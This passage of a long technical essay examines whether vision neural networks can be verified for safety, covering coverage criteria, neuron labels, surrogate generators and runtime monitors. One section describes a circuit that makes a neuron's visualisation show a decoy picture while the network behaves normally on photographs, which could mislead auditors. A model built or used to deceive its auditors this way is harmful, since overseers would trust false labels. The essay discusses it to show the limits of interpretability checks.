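In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and Kroening set a stricter standard. They adapted a test from aviation, modified condition/decision coverage, which regulators expect for the most critical flight software. It requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a network, the conditions are the neurons of one layer and the decision is a neuron in the next. In the basic version, two tests cover a pair of neurons if

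- the first neuron fires in one test and is silent in the other;
- every other neuron in its layer fires in both tests or in neither;
- the second neuron fires in one test and is silent in the other.

Other versions count large changes in a neuron's output, even if the neuron fires both times.

The small network has four such pairs, and the inputs (1, −1), (4, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover them all. The first two inputs cover the pair of B and C. A fires for both, while B goes from silent to firing and C goes from firing to silent. The input (4, 3) refutes the false conjecture, because A fires and C does not. Any two tests that cover this pair must include such an input, since C can fire only when A does. To meet the stricter criterion, testers must find the canceling neuron that the early curve detector might have.

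It also takes much more computation. Two adjacent layers of 250 neurons each contain 62,500 pairs. Two ordinary photographs will almost never differ in just one neuron of a layer, so Sun and colleagues compute suitable inputs by solving systems of linear conditions. These inputs are artificial variations on an image, and a camera may never record anything like them.

Raising neuron coverage would be worth the effort if it led testers to more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by adding a reward for higher coverage to existing methods for creating adversarial examples. The resulting tests revealed fewer faults, looked less natural, and were more biased towards certain labels. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues attributed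 the good results of earlier tools mainly to their search for adversarial examples rather than to coverage. Such examples exist almost everywhere among the possible inputs, so a tool that searches for them will find them.

Defenders of coverage can reasonably reply that the "faults" in such experiments are mostly adversarial examples, and that a measure could be poor at finding these and still point to ordinary situations that the tests neglect. They can also reply that the problem may be counting neurons one by one. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that the existing criteria are poor indicators of a test suite's quality. They instead measure how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary across the tests, including how its neurons vary together. ARC's researchers also moved away from single neurons, for a similar reason. The new measure may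 well be a better guide to which tests are missing, but it does not make coverage a measure of safety.

Tests chosen for coverage also don't give a reliable estimate of how often a system will fail on the road. If engineers draw photographs at random from the conditions in which a car will drive, the share the system gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of its error rate there, with a known margin of error. A suite designed to make rare neurons fire is not a random sample, so its failure rate may be far above or below the rate on the road, and there is no general way to convert one into the other. The suite can show that a fault exists, but if it finds none, engineers learn nothing about the images it left out. It can reach full neuron coverage without any photographs of trucks, as long as buses, trains and shipping containers make the same neurons fire.

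## Does a neuron's firing mean what its label says?

A row of shipping containers can make a neuron labeled "truck" fire. This hardly matters to testers who only want every neuron to fire once. But a proof that the "truck" neuron fires whenever the "wheels" and "cargo box" neurons do is about three neurons, and it supports a claim about trucks only if their labels are right.

### A neuron for cats and cars

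*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example of a neuron without a neat label. The neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that fires for several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. Anthropic (2023) cited the same neuron as a reason to think that single neurons are not natural units for human understanding.

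*Zoom In* also described a car detector in this network whose signal spreads into neurons that seemed to detect mainly dogs. Olah and colleagues explained this by *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in the same neurons, because those features rarely appear together.

Neither case prevents a verifier from proving rules about the neurons. Let m be the output of the cat-and-car neuron, w the output of a "wheels" neuron and e the output of an "ears" neuron, and suppose the score for "car" is m + w and the score for "cat" is m + e. A verifier can prove, for every array of pixel values, that "car" beats "cat" whenever w is greater than e. Because m cancels out, this proof depends on the labels of the other two neurons. If a rule that relied on the cat-and-car neuron alone, such as "whenever m is positive, the label is 'car'", were true,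 the system would mislabel every cat that makes that neuron fire.

Superposition causes a different problem. Suppose two neurons, with outputs d₁ and d₂, each output 1 for a different breed of dog, and both output 1 for a car. A later neuron that computes ReLU(d₁ + d₂ − 1) fires for cars but not for either breed alone. We can easily prove that this "car" neuron fires whenever both outputs are at least 1. But a photograph of the two breeds side by side also gives d₁ = d₂ = 1, so the proof holds for that photograph even though there is no car in it.

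### How researchers choose and score a label

The simplest way to label a neuron is to run many photographs through the network, pick the ones that produce the neuron's highest outputs, and name what they have in common. *Feature visualisation* instead creates a picture by adjusting pixel values step by step to raise the neuron's output.

Other methods automate the naming, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* describes several of them. Network Dissection uses images in which people have marked concepts pixel by pixel, and measures how well the marked areas overlap with the areas where the neuron is active. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to compare the images with a list of words, so nobody has to mark concepts. MILAN trains a network to write free-form descriptions.

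All of these methods need a score for how well a label fits. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) compares five. *Accuracy* is the share of images on which the neuron fires and the concept is present, or the neuron doesn't fire and the concept is absent. *Precision* is the share of firings for which the concept is present, and *recall* is the share of images with the concept for which the neuron fires. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of images on which the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept gives a higher neuron output than a randomly chosen image without it.

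Two of the neurons that Yan and colleagues simulated show that the choice of score matters. The researchers count only the strongest 5% of each neuron's outputs as firing, so both neurons fire for 5% of images.

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Fires, concept present | 3% | 0.09% |
| Fires, concept absent | 2% | 4.91% |
| Silent, concept present | 2% | 0.01% |
| Silent, concept absent | 93% | 94.99% |
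| Accuracy | 96% | 95.1% |
| Precision | 60% | 1.8% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| IoU | 43% | 1.8% |

The label for the rare concept is 95% accurate overall but wrong for 98% of the neuron's firings. A neuron that never fired would be 99.9% accurate for the same concept.

Precision and recall matter for different safety claims. Precision lets someone infer a truck from a firing neuron. The requirement that no truck is labelled "car" depends on recall, because it covers every truck.

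*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tests something close to recall. It takes the 20 images that activate a neuron most, crops them to the region that matters, clusters the crops and uses CLIP to propose labels for each cluster. It then generates new pictures from each label and counts how many activate the neuron strongly. One neuron in the classifier ResNet-18 had two plausible labels. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time, and pictures of "small round beards" 26%.

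In the layer just before the scores of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, generated pictures of a neuron's labelled concept activated the neuron in 45% to 58% of cases when the label came from earlier methods, and in about 86% when it came from the new method. Some of this gain may come from selection, since the new method filters out neurons without a distinct response. The 86% rate is still well short of what a safety argument would need, even for pictures that show little except the concept.

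### A guarantee for labels

A label that fits a neuron well on one set of images might fit it badly on another. Yan and colleagues bound this risk by treating labelling as machine learning in reverse. Labelling is a search for a concept that matches a neuron, while training is a search for a network that matches a human concept, so the same theory applies to both.

Suppose someone scores k candidate concepts on n images drawn independently from some distribution. For accuracy, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the k measured scores lies within

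√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value over the whole distribution. For precision, n is the number of images that make the neuron fire.

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so a neuron that fires for 5% of them provides 2,500 firings. If someone picks the best label from 3,000 words, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 4.8 percentage points, so a measured precision of 98% guarantees a true precision of only 93.2%. With a single concept chosen in advance, the margin would be 2.7 points. The margin is wider for 3,000 words because searching through more words makes it more likely that one of them fits by luck.

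Some scores require more images when a concept is rare. For a concept present in one image out of 1,000, AUROC requires about 1,000 times as many images as accuracy to reach the same margin.

This is a theorem, but it gives a different kind of guarantee from a verifier's. It has a probability δ of failing because of an unlucky sample. Even when it holds, it bounds only an average, so the label can still be wrong for any particular image. It also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the sample, so it would not cover a neuron labelled on holiday photographs and then used on a motorway at night.

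The theorem also takes the concept function as given. That function comes from human annotations or from another network that estimates whether the concept is present. If it comes from a network, a high score may only mean that the neuron's activity matches that network's estimates. Concept maps from CLIP have the same weakness.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the right concept is on the list. It guarantees only that the chosen label is nearly as good as the best one available, which may be poor. Yan and colleagues warn of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to markings specific to one hospital. If "hospital marking" isn't on the list, more X-rays from the same hospital won't reveal the mistake. As a partial safeguard, Yan and colleagues repeat the labelling on many resampled sets of images and report a set of possible concepts for each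 neuron instead of one.

### The cat neuron gets a new label

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the interpretations of the cat-and-car neuron and the dog neurons that he had helped to publish in *Zoom In*. The Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 reports the details in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to flames, the spray from a fireboat and the pointed faces of foxes, while round things such as balls and wheels push its activation in the opposite direction. The supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, whether dogs or cars.

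Cammarata also found no later neuron that recovers the car from the "dog" neurons, though superposition would require one, and he knows of no other published circuit of that kind. He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that extend step by step to related features. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

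If he is right, labels can be much more accurate than people thought, which would help somewhat with proofs. But even if "V shape" is a perfect label, the neuron still fires for both cats and cars, and knowing why doesn't make it better at separating them. A proof about objects would have to combine many such properties, each shared by many different things, and show that the combination identifies a particular kind of object, such as trucks.

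### Which networks are clean?

Cammarata's evidence for vision comes mainly from InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He then updated the design with later improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he retrains the original design, the deep layers are still hard to interpret, although the least legible neurons he could find did at least respond to related things. Engineers therefore can't assume that the result applies to the networks they already use.

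He also trained the updated network at sizes that differ by a factor of 300, and it was broadly readable at every size. In another experiment, which 雷峰网 describes, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons stayed readable and responded to a broader range of features, whereas superposition would predict a jumble of unrelated ones. One neuron replaced ten curve detectors for different angles.

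That is good evidence against arbitrary mixing, but it poses a problem for proofs about trucks. Cammarata reports that when a network has less room, one car neuron covers many kinds of car. By the same logic, a small network, which is the kind verifiers can handle, might have a single perfectly legible "vehicle" neuron that fires for both cars and trucks.

The rest of the new evidence concerns language models:

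| Study | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | About 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | A neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |

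A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output, since neurons in these models can output negative numbers too. Cammarata calls his percentages a rough guide that depends on what one counts as a single job and how many weak responses one includes.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concede in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to his essay, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their 95% is an accuracy, so precision can still be low. If a neuron fired in one passage out of 100, and its description missed 5% of the firings and wrongly predicted firing in 5% of the other passages, only 16% of the predicted firings would be real.

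They also found that the descriptions work best for strong outputs, roughly the top and bottom 3%. So a proof should perhaps not count every output above zero as firing. A verifier can also start from the condition "the output of 'wheels' is at least 5". The label is then more likely to be right, but fewer images, including fewer trucks, meet the condition.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama makes the same contribution, the name "John", in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in texts about who wrote the Gospel of John. A proof that starts from this neuron firing could not establish which of the two subjects the text is about. The 1% figure is therefore compatible with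 neurons that fire for several unrelated things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* used single neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If vision networks behave the same way, a detector trained to find trucks, as the third view proposes, would probably beat the best "truck" neuron.

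Other researchers are unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand under 0.01% of how the best models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay's claim.

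In the most concrete reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their loss, a measure of prediction error, from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't refute the claim that each neuron is readable, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of the 90% figure. But an argument that relied on thousands of labels would need each of them to be almost perfect.

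On balance, the old examples no longer support the view that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, and the case for readable neurons in the updated InceptionV1 looks strong. But for vision, there is no count of how often a neuron fires for something other than what its label says. "Easily interpretable" is a judgement about whether a person can say what the neuron does.

### Pictures that mislead

Cammarata blames the original mistakes partly on feature visualisation. ImageNet contains many more photographs of dogs than of cars, so a program that searches for the picture that most activates a neuron tends to add fur and whiskers, and people conclude that the neuron detects animals. His newer method keeps the search close to pictures that activate the network as real photographs do, and also examines what suppresses the neuron.

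Visualisations can also mislead by design. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built circuits that make a visualisation show an arbitrary picture while the network behaves normally on photographs. A simple version shows how this is possible. Let a be the output that the network needs and b the output for a decoy. Suppose another neuron outputs s, which is 0 for photographs and 1 for the artificial pictures that visualisation produces. The circuit computes

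ReLU(a − Ks) + ReLU(b − K(1 − s))

where K is larger than a or b can ever be. For a photograph, the second term is zero and the result is a. For an artificial picture, the first term is zero and the result is b. Someone who labels the neuron from its visualisation will describe the decoy.

A verifier would still get the arithmetic right, because a proof for all inputs has to cover both values of s, but it cannot check the label. Such a circuit is unlikely to arise by accident, but it matters if the company that built the network also supplies the labels and has a reason to make the network look safe.

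### What a robustness proof rests on

Labels also help explain why a proof works. Suppose the score for "truck" minus the score for "car" is 2a + 0.5b − 0.4c, where a, b and c are the outputs of three neurons. Throughout a region around a photograph, a lies between 1 and 1.5, b between 0 and 1, and c between 0 and 2. The lowest possible difference is 2 + 0 − 0.8 = 1.2, so "truck" always scores higher than "car" in that region. The neuron with output b adds nothing to this minimum, so the proof would succeed without it. The proof works because a is always large enough to outweigh c, and it is just as valid if the neuron with output a responds to the road under the truck rather than to the truck itself.

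In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) extracted small sets of neurons sufficient for a proof and displayed the parts of the image those neurons were sensitive to. Proofs for ordinary networks relied more on spurious features than did proofs for networks trained to be robust. Training a network to make its robustness easy to prove removed the most spurious features, but sometimes removed meaningful ones too. Training that combined this with adversarial examples fell in between.

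This is a useful check on a certificate, since two networks with the same certified accuracy may rely on very different features. But a person still has to look at the pictures to decide which features are spurious, so uncertainty in the labels carries over to the result.

### Three labels that are right 98% of the time

As noted earlier, it has been proved that "truck" fires whenever "wheels" and "cargo box" both fire. The table shows how often the three labels would all be right together if each were right on 98% of the images to which this fact applies.

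| | No assumption about the errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three labels are right | 94% to 98% | 94.1% |
| At least one label is right | 98% to 100% | 99.9992% |

Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the worst case for the first row is that the three labels fail on different images, so their 2% error rates add up to 6%. If the errors are independent, the total falls only slightly, to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. With 50 neurons at the same error rate, every image could have at least one wrong label in the worst case, and even if the errors were independent, all the labels would be right for only 36% of images.

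In the second row, the chance that all three labels fail together is 8 in a million if they fail independently, but could be as high as 2% if they don't. A mural of a truck might well make all three labels wrong at once. CLIP and ResNet18 made the same mistakes far more often than expected by chance, and neurons in a single network have even more in common than two separate networks do.

These numbers also rely on a convenient assumption about where the 98% comes from. Researchers usually measure a label over all of a neuron's firings, and the proved fact applies to only some of them. Suppose "wheels" fires for 10% of all images, "cargo box" for 5%, "truck" for 2%, and the first two together for 1%. Two per cent of each neuron's firings are errors, which amounts to 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.04% of all images. In the worst case, all of these errors fall on different images within the 1% to which the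 fact applies. Up to 34% of those images would then have a wrong label, and the guarantee drops from 94% to 66%. In general,

share of images with a wrong label ≤ (e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + e₃p₃) / q

where eᵢ is the error rate of a label, pᵢ the share of images for which its neuron fires, and q the share to which the fact applies. The true share is probably much lower, because an image that also makes "cargo box" fire is more likely to have real wheels in it. But that is something to measure, and the proof gives no help with it.

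Sampling error weakens the guarantee further. If the 98% was measured on 2,500 images that make all three neurons fire, and each label was the best of 3,000 words, the formula of Yan and colleagues guarantees, with 95% confidence, that all three labels are right for about 79% of such images. A sharper inequality would give about 89%. As with the digit patterns, counting how many of those 2,500 images show a truck would give a better estimate. The proof adds certainty that the "truck" neuron fires for every other image that makes the "wheels" and "cargo box" neurons fire.

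None of these percentages covers trucks for which one of the neurons doesn't fire. Suppose the "wheels" and "cargo box" neurons each fire for 60% of trucks, like the neuron with the common concept above. Both then fire for 36% of trucks if their firing is independent, and for between 20% and 60% if it isn't.

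## Can the images a system will meet be described?

Even if every neuron's label were perfect, a claim about trucks would still need a definition of the images it covers. Nobody can define that set in pixels, so researchers prove claims about sets they can describe, which are usually far too large or far too small.

### Too many images or too few

The largest set of images a proof could cover contains every array of pixel values. Such a proof would cover any image the system could meet, but most useful claims are false on this set for uninteresting reasons. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to give one of its ten labels to random static, so the claim that its labels are always right is false however well it handles photographs. When a verifier returns static as a counterexample, engineers learn little about how the classifier will behave on a road.

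Pixel regions around known photographs have the opposite problem, because they leave out nearly all new photographs. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph may change by up to 2 steps in either direction, the region contains up to 5^3072 images, a number with 2,148 digits. Regions around all 5,000 training photographs of trucks would contain up to 5,000 times as many images, but hardly any new photograph of a truck. For the digits, regions around the training images covered none of the test images. Enlarging the regions mostly adds noise, and eventually adds pictures of other things.

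### Images with more than one right label

Even a small region around an image sometimes contains pictures of other things. A verifier that slightly changes a handwritten 0 may produce an image that a person could reasonably read as a 6. If the network then answers 6, local robustness does not hold, but the answer is hard to call a mistake.

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The paper lets an image have several valid labels and calls a counterexample a false positive if the network's answer is one of them. Since people cannot label thousands of counterexamples, the researchers used other classifiers instead, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as valid if about 30% of these classifiers gave it. The researchers then checked the verdicts by hand for one network per dataset. The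 verifier was α,β-CROWN, and each pixel value could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the other classifiers | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| False positives after checking by hand | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The last row is calculated from the published counts, which do not match the 12.86% the paper reports for MNIST. With either figure, the substitute for human judgement was poor. It missed 44 of the 79 false positives on MNIST and 27 of the 35 on CIFAR-10.

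Afzal and colleagues also changed the specification to allow any label that the other classifiers gave the original image. On the same MNIST network, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%. They conclude that ordinary local robustness is too strict and can make a verifier reject a trustworthy network. That is true for some images, but the effect is small, since the verifier proved the new specification for 307 of 993 images, up from 294 under the old one, and about nine in ten of the original counterexamples were real mistakes.

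Disputed labels may matter more on the road than in these datasets. CIFAR-10 leaves out pickups, but a camera in traffic will record many of them. A specification can allow both "automobile" and "truck" as labels for a pickup, but someone must then define which images show pickups, which is no easier than defining which images show trucks.

### Mistakes that a system can tolerate

A specification can also permit labels that are wrong but harmless. Mistaking a truck for a car may matter little if the system brakes for both, while mistaking a pedestrian for a car could lead it to predict quite different movements. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) puts labels into groups and uses a verifier to try to prove that the answer stays within a group.

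A verifier can prove the broader category of the system's answer even when the bounds are too loose to settle the exact label. Suppose the score for "truck" lies between 2 and 5, "car" between 1 and 4, and "dog" between 0.1 and 0.5. Either "truck" or "car" could be highest, but "dog" can't, because its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score for "truck". The verifier has therefore proved that the answer is a vehicle without any further splitting.

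Marzari and colleagues tested this on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs with α,β-CROWN and a limit of 100 seconds for each.

| Largest change per pixel value | What has to stay the same | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | The exact label | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 step | The subgroup, such as mammals | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 step | Vehicle or animal | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 steps | The exact label | 27 | 11 | 12 |
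| 2 steps | The subgroup, such as mammals | 36 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 steps | Vehicle or animal | 45 | 1 | 4 |

At 2 steps, the number of proofs rises from 27 to 45. The usefulness of the extra proofs depends on the groups, which people choose by judgement. In this experiment, the subgroup of land vehicles contains horses as well as cars, so a proof at that level allows a car to be labelled "horse". Any group of vehicles also allows the one mistake that the requirement about trucks forbids. To use such a group, engineers need to argue, based on the system claim, that the rest of the machine treats trucks and cars alike.

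Groups also don't account for the direction of a mistake. Marzari and colleagues, for example, put stop and yield signs in one group of critical signs. A car that stops at a yield sign loses a few seconds, but a car that only yields at a stop sign may cause a crash. They suggest that the system could slow down and stop for any sign in the group, which would solve this. Otherwise, a safer rule would let the system classify a yield sign as "stop" but not a stop sign as "yield".

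These changes to the permitted labels make more claims provable, but every proof still covers only the surroundings of one photograph.

### A generator in place of the camera

A *surrogate* can extend a proof to images of scenes that nobody has photographed. It is a learned generator g that turns a description of a scene into an image g(s, z). The input s is the state of the system, such as the distance to an obstacle, and z lists other conditions, such as the lighting. The verifier treats the generator and the vision network as one larger network with inputs s and z, and proves a claim for every value of s and z within given ranges.

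This is the first section's idea of defining images by how they arise, and it largely solves the problem of ground truth. If an engineer asks the generator for a truck at 30 metres, the image should show a truck at 30 metres, and nobody has to label it.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use surrogates to check an emergency braking system. A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance d from the camera image, and another uses the estimate and the true speed v to choose a braking command u between 0 and 1. Every 0.05 seconds, the state changes to

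d′ = d − 0.05v
v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

in metres and metres per second. The verifier divides all distances up to 60 metres and all speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 10,000 cells and handles each cell separately. For the cell with distances from 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 12 to 12.3 m/s, it proceeds as follows:

1. It bounds every pixel value that the generator can produce for these distances and for all permitted conditions z.
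2. From these it bounds the estimated distance, and then the braking command.
3. It uses the equations to bound the next distance and speed.
4. It repeats this for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. If the vehicle always stops before the obstacle, the cell is safe.

The bounds widen quickly. If step 2 could not narrow the braking command at all, the new speed could be anywhere from 11.60 to 12.17 m/s. That range is almost twice as wide as the previous one, and the next step would start from it.

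Akinwande and colleagues reduce this growth partly by working backwards as well. They compute which states could lead to a collision and show that the vehicle can't be in any of them after a certain number of steps. This settled 3,774 cells. The table compares their method with the best earlier one.

| Surrogate | Method | Proved safe | Refuted | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
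| Greyscale GAN | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method resolved the 38% of cells that the earlier one had left open. On the colour version, it has resolved over 80% of the cells, and nearly all of the rest have yet to be analysed.

More than a third of the cells are unsafe, but most of these would be unsafe whatever the vision network did. Full braking slows the vehicle by 7.93 m/s every second, so from 30 m/s it needs about 57 metres to stop. In roughly 32% of the grid, the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, so no controller could prevent the collision.

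The two kinds of surrogate differ in what z means. A GAN (generative adversarial network) learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and its z is random noise. A proof for all values of z between −0.8 and 0.8 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular range of weather. In the world model of Akinwande and colleagues, each number in z is a physical quantity, so a proof covers a definite range of conditions. The world model also reproduced unseen images better, with a structural similarity of 0.82 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.49 for the colour GAN.

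But the world model's z can only rescale and shift the image and its last layer of features. It can make a scene darker, for example, but it can't add a second vehicle or change the obstacle's shape. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels and imitate those from a driving simulator. For the colour version, the researchers also replaced the original distance estimator with one that is easier to verify. With a budget of 10 GPU-hours, the replacement allowed 120 proofs instead of 10, but its average error was 0.38 metres instead of 0.17.

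### Should a surrogate include variation?

Yuang Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, take the opposite approach and remove the random noise z, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. (They are not the Geng and colleagues who studied activation patterns.) They argue that the noise only makes the verifier consider images the camera would never record. Their bounds on how well the system met its goal were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those obtained with a GAN.

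They tried this on four small control tasks, each lasting 20 steps, with a time limit of 400 or 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. The share of starting states left unresolved was about 1% for driving a car up a hill, 4% for swinging a pendulum, 8% for balancing a pole on a cart and 56% for braking behind a stopped vehicle. Part of the improvement came from dividing the starting states into cells by cutting along whichever quantity most changes the controller's actions. For the pole, this left 8.18% of starting states unresolved, compared with 21.88% when cutting along every quantity at once.

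Akinwande and colleagues object that a generator that produces only one image per state leaves out the variation that makes vision hard to verify. They are surely right about road safety, since a proof for one kind of light does not cover glare or fog. Yuang Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may work poorly with large changes in lighting and with cluttered backgrounds.

They also train the generator to produce images to which the controller responds as it does to real ones. This is a good measure of a surrogate's faithfulness, because an image can differ from the camera's in thousands of background pixels without changing the controller's action. On the hill task, this training reduced the average error in the action from 0.25 to 0.02. But the generator then depends on the controller, so engineers would probably have to retrain it whenever the controller changed.

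Neither group has a proof about a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and Yuang Geng and colleagues also say that their certificates hold only for the surrogate system. A safety margin could help. If the simulated vehicle always stops at least 2 metres before the obstacle, and the real one never ends up more than 1.5 metres from where the simulation puts it, the real one is safe too. But the 1.5-metre limit is an assumption about real images that only measurement can support. Yuang Geng and colleagues leave a statistical bound of this kind to future work.

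### Contracts about the error

If a measured error bound is necessary anyway, a proof can start from that bound and do without the generator. The perception contracts mentioned in the first section take this approach, and the braking equations show how it works. From 20 m/s, full braking stops the vehicle in about 26 metres. Suppose a simple controller brakes fully as soon as the estimated distance falls to 30 metres. The vehicle travels 1 metre between two images, so it stops in time if the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long. This limit on the error is the contract, and proving that it suffices requires no description of images. Testing the contract requires no definition of a truck either, only the distance to the object, which a distance sensor can measure.

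However, according to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, researchers studying such contracts had not examined what happens when the images differ from those for which engineers established the bound. For example, a distance estimator tested in summer may violate its contract when it snows.

### What 3,000 images can show

Suppose engineers test a classifier on 3,000 independent photographs of trucks, and it never answers "car". If its true rate of confusion is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when

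p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 0.1%. That is a respectable result for a test, but it is far from "never". If 1,000 cars each meet 100 trucks a day, a rate of 0.1% means 100 confusions a day.

The photographs also have to be independent. A camera recording 30 images a second will produce 3,000 photographs of the same truck in 100 seconds, but they provide hardly more evidence than a few would.

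*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* describes a way to carry this kind of uncertainty through to a claim about the whole system. In one example, a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill while a vision network estimates its position from noisy images. The method has three steps.

The researchers divide the car's positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles and record 100 estimates in each. They sort the estimation errors by size and compute a confidence interval for how often each size occurs. At 95% confidence, an error seen once in 100 images could have a true rate anywhere from almost 0 to about 8%.

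Second, a program called a model checker computes the lowest probability of success consistent with all these intervals, assuming the worst at every step. For some starting states, this lowest probability was 99.91%, but those states were easy. In one, the car was already at top speed and only a seventh of the track's length from the goal.

Third, the researchers collect new images where the system will operate and estimate the probability that its error rates lie within the original intervals. This gives a guarantee with two probabilities, for example "we are 75% confident that the system succeeds at least 90% of the time here".

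In a second example, an agent moves towards a point whose location it can only estimate. The method guaranteed a success probability of between 69% and 84%, depending on the starting position, although the agent succeeded in every trial in the original environment. The guarantees are therefore very conservative, and they are also sensitive to the size of the tiles. In one comparison, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit to 0.75 raised the guarantee from 4% to 70%, with no change to the system.

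The third step worked well in clear cases. The confidence was 65% to 78% in the original environment and 0% in ten environments where the estimates had a strong bias. But the researchers left out environments with a weaker bias because they couldn't establish which group these belonged in, and such environments may be the most dangerous in practice. The confidence figures are medians over all the tiles, so up to half of the tiles may match less well. The formal theorem is for the most conservative version, which uses the worst tile, and the researchers found that version too sensitive to tiles with little data.

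This approach takes images directly from the environment, so it doesn't need to describe them. But its guarantee is a probability, and engineers must first visit the environment and record the true state for every image.

### Monitors that reject unfamiliar images

Engineers can also have the system check each image when it arrives. This is much easier than describing the whole set in advance, because each check covers only one image.

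One kind of monitor stores, during testing, the pattern of neurons in a chosen layer that fire for each training image the network labels correctly. When the network later labels a new image "car", the monitor compares the image's pattern with the stored patterns for "car". If the closest one differs in more than, say, two neurons, the monitor warns that the image is unfamiliar, and the vehicle can slow down or rely on another sensor. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more mistakes.

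A monitor can also make a conditional proof usable. In the work of Cheng and colleagues on bends, the proof applies whenever the monitor raises no warning. But the monitor checks whether a pattern is familiar, not whether the network's answer is correct. A truck that produces the usual pattern for a car will pass the check, and the network is likely to answer "car".

Measured miss rates for monitors vary widely. The monitor of Hu and colleagues, which uses concept strengths instead of activation patterns, missed about 84% of the classifier's mistakes. Another method goes to the other extreme. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, had the model LLaVA list the traffic objects in each of 1,000 street photographs five times. A second model, GPT-4o, checked whether the first list agreed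 with the other four. (Both models are now old.)

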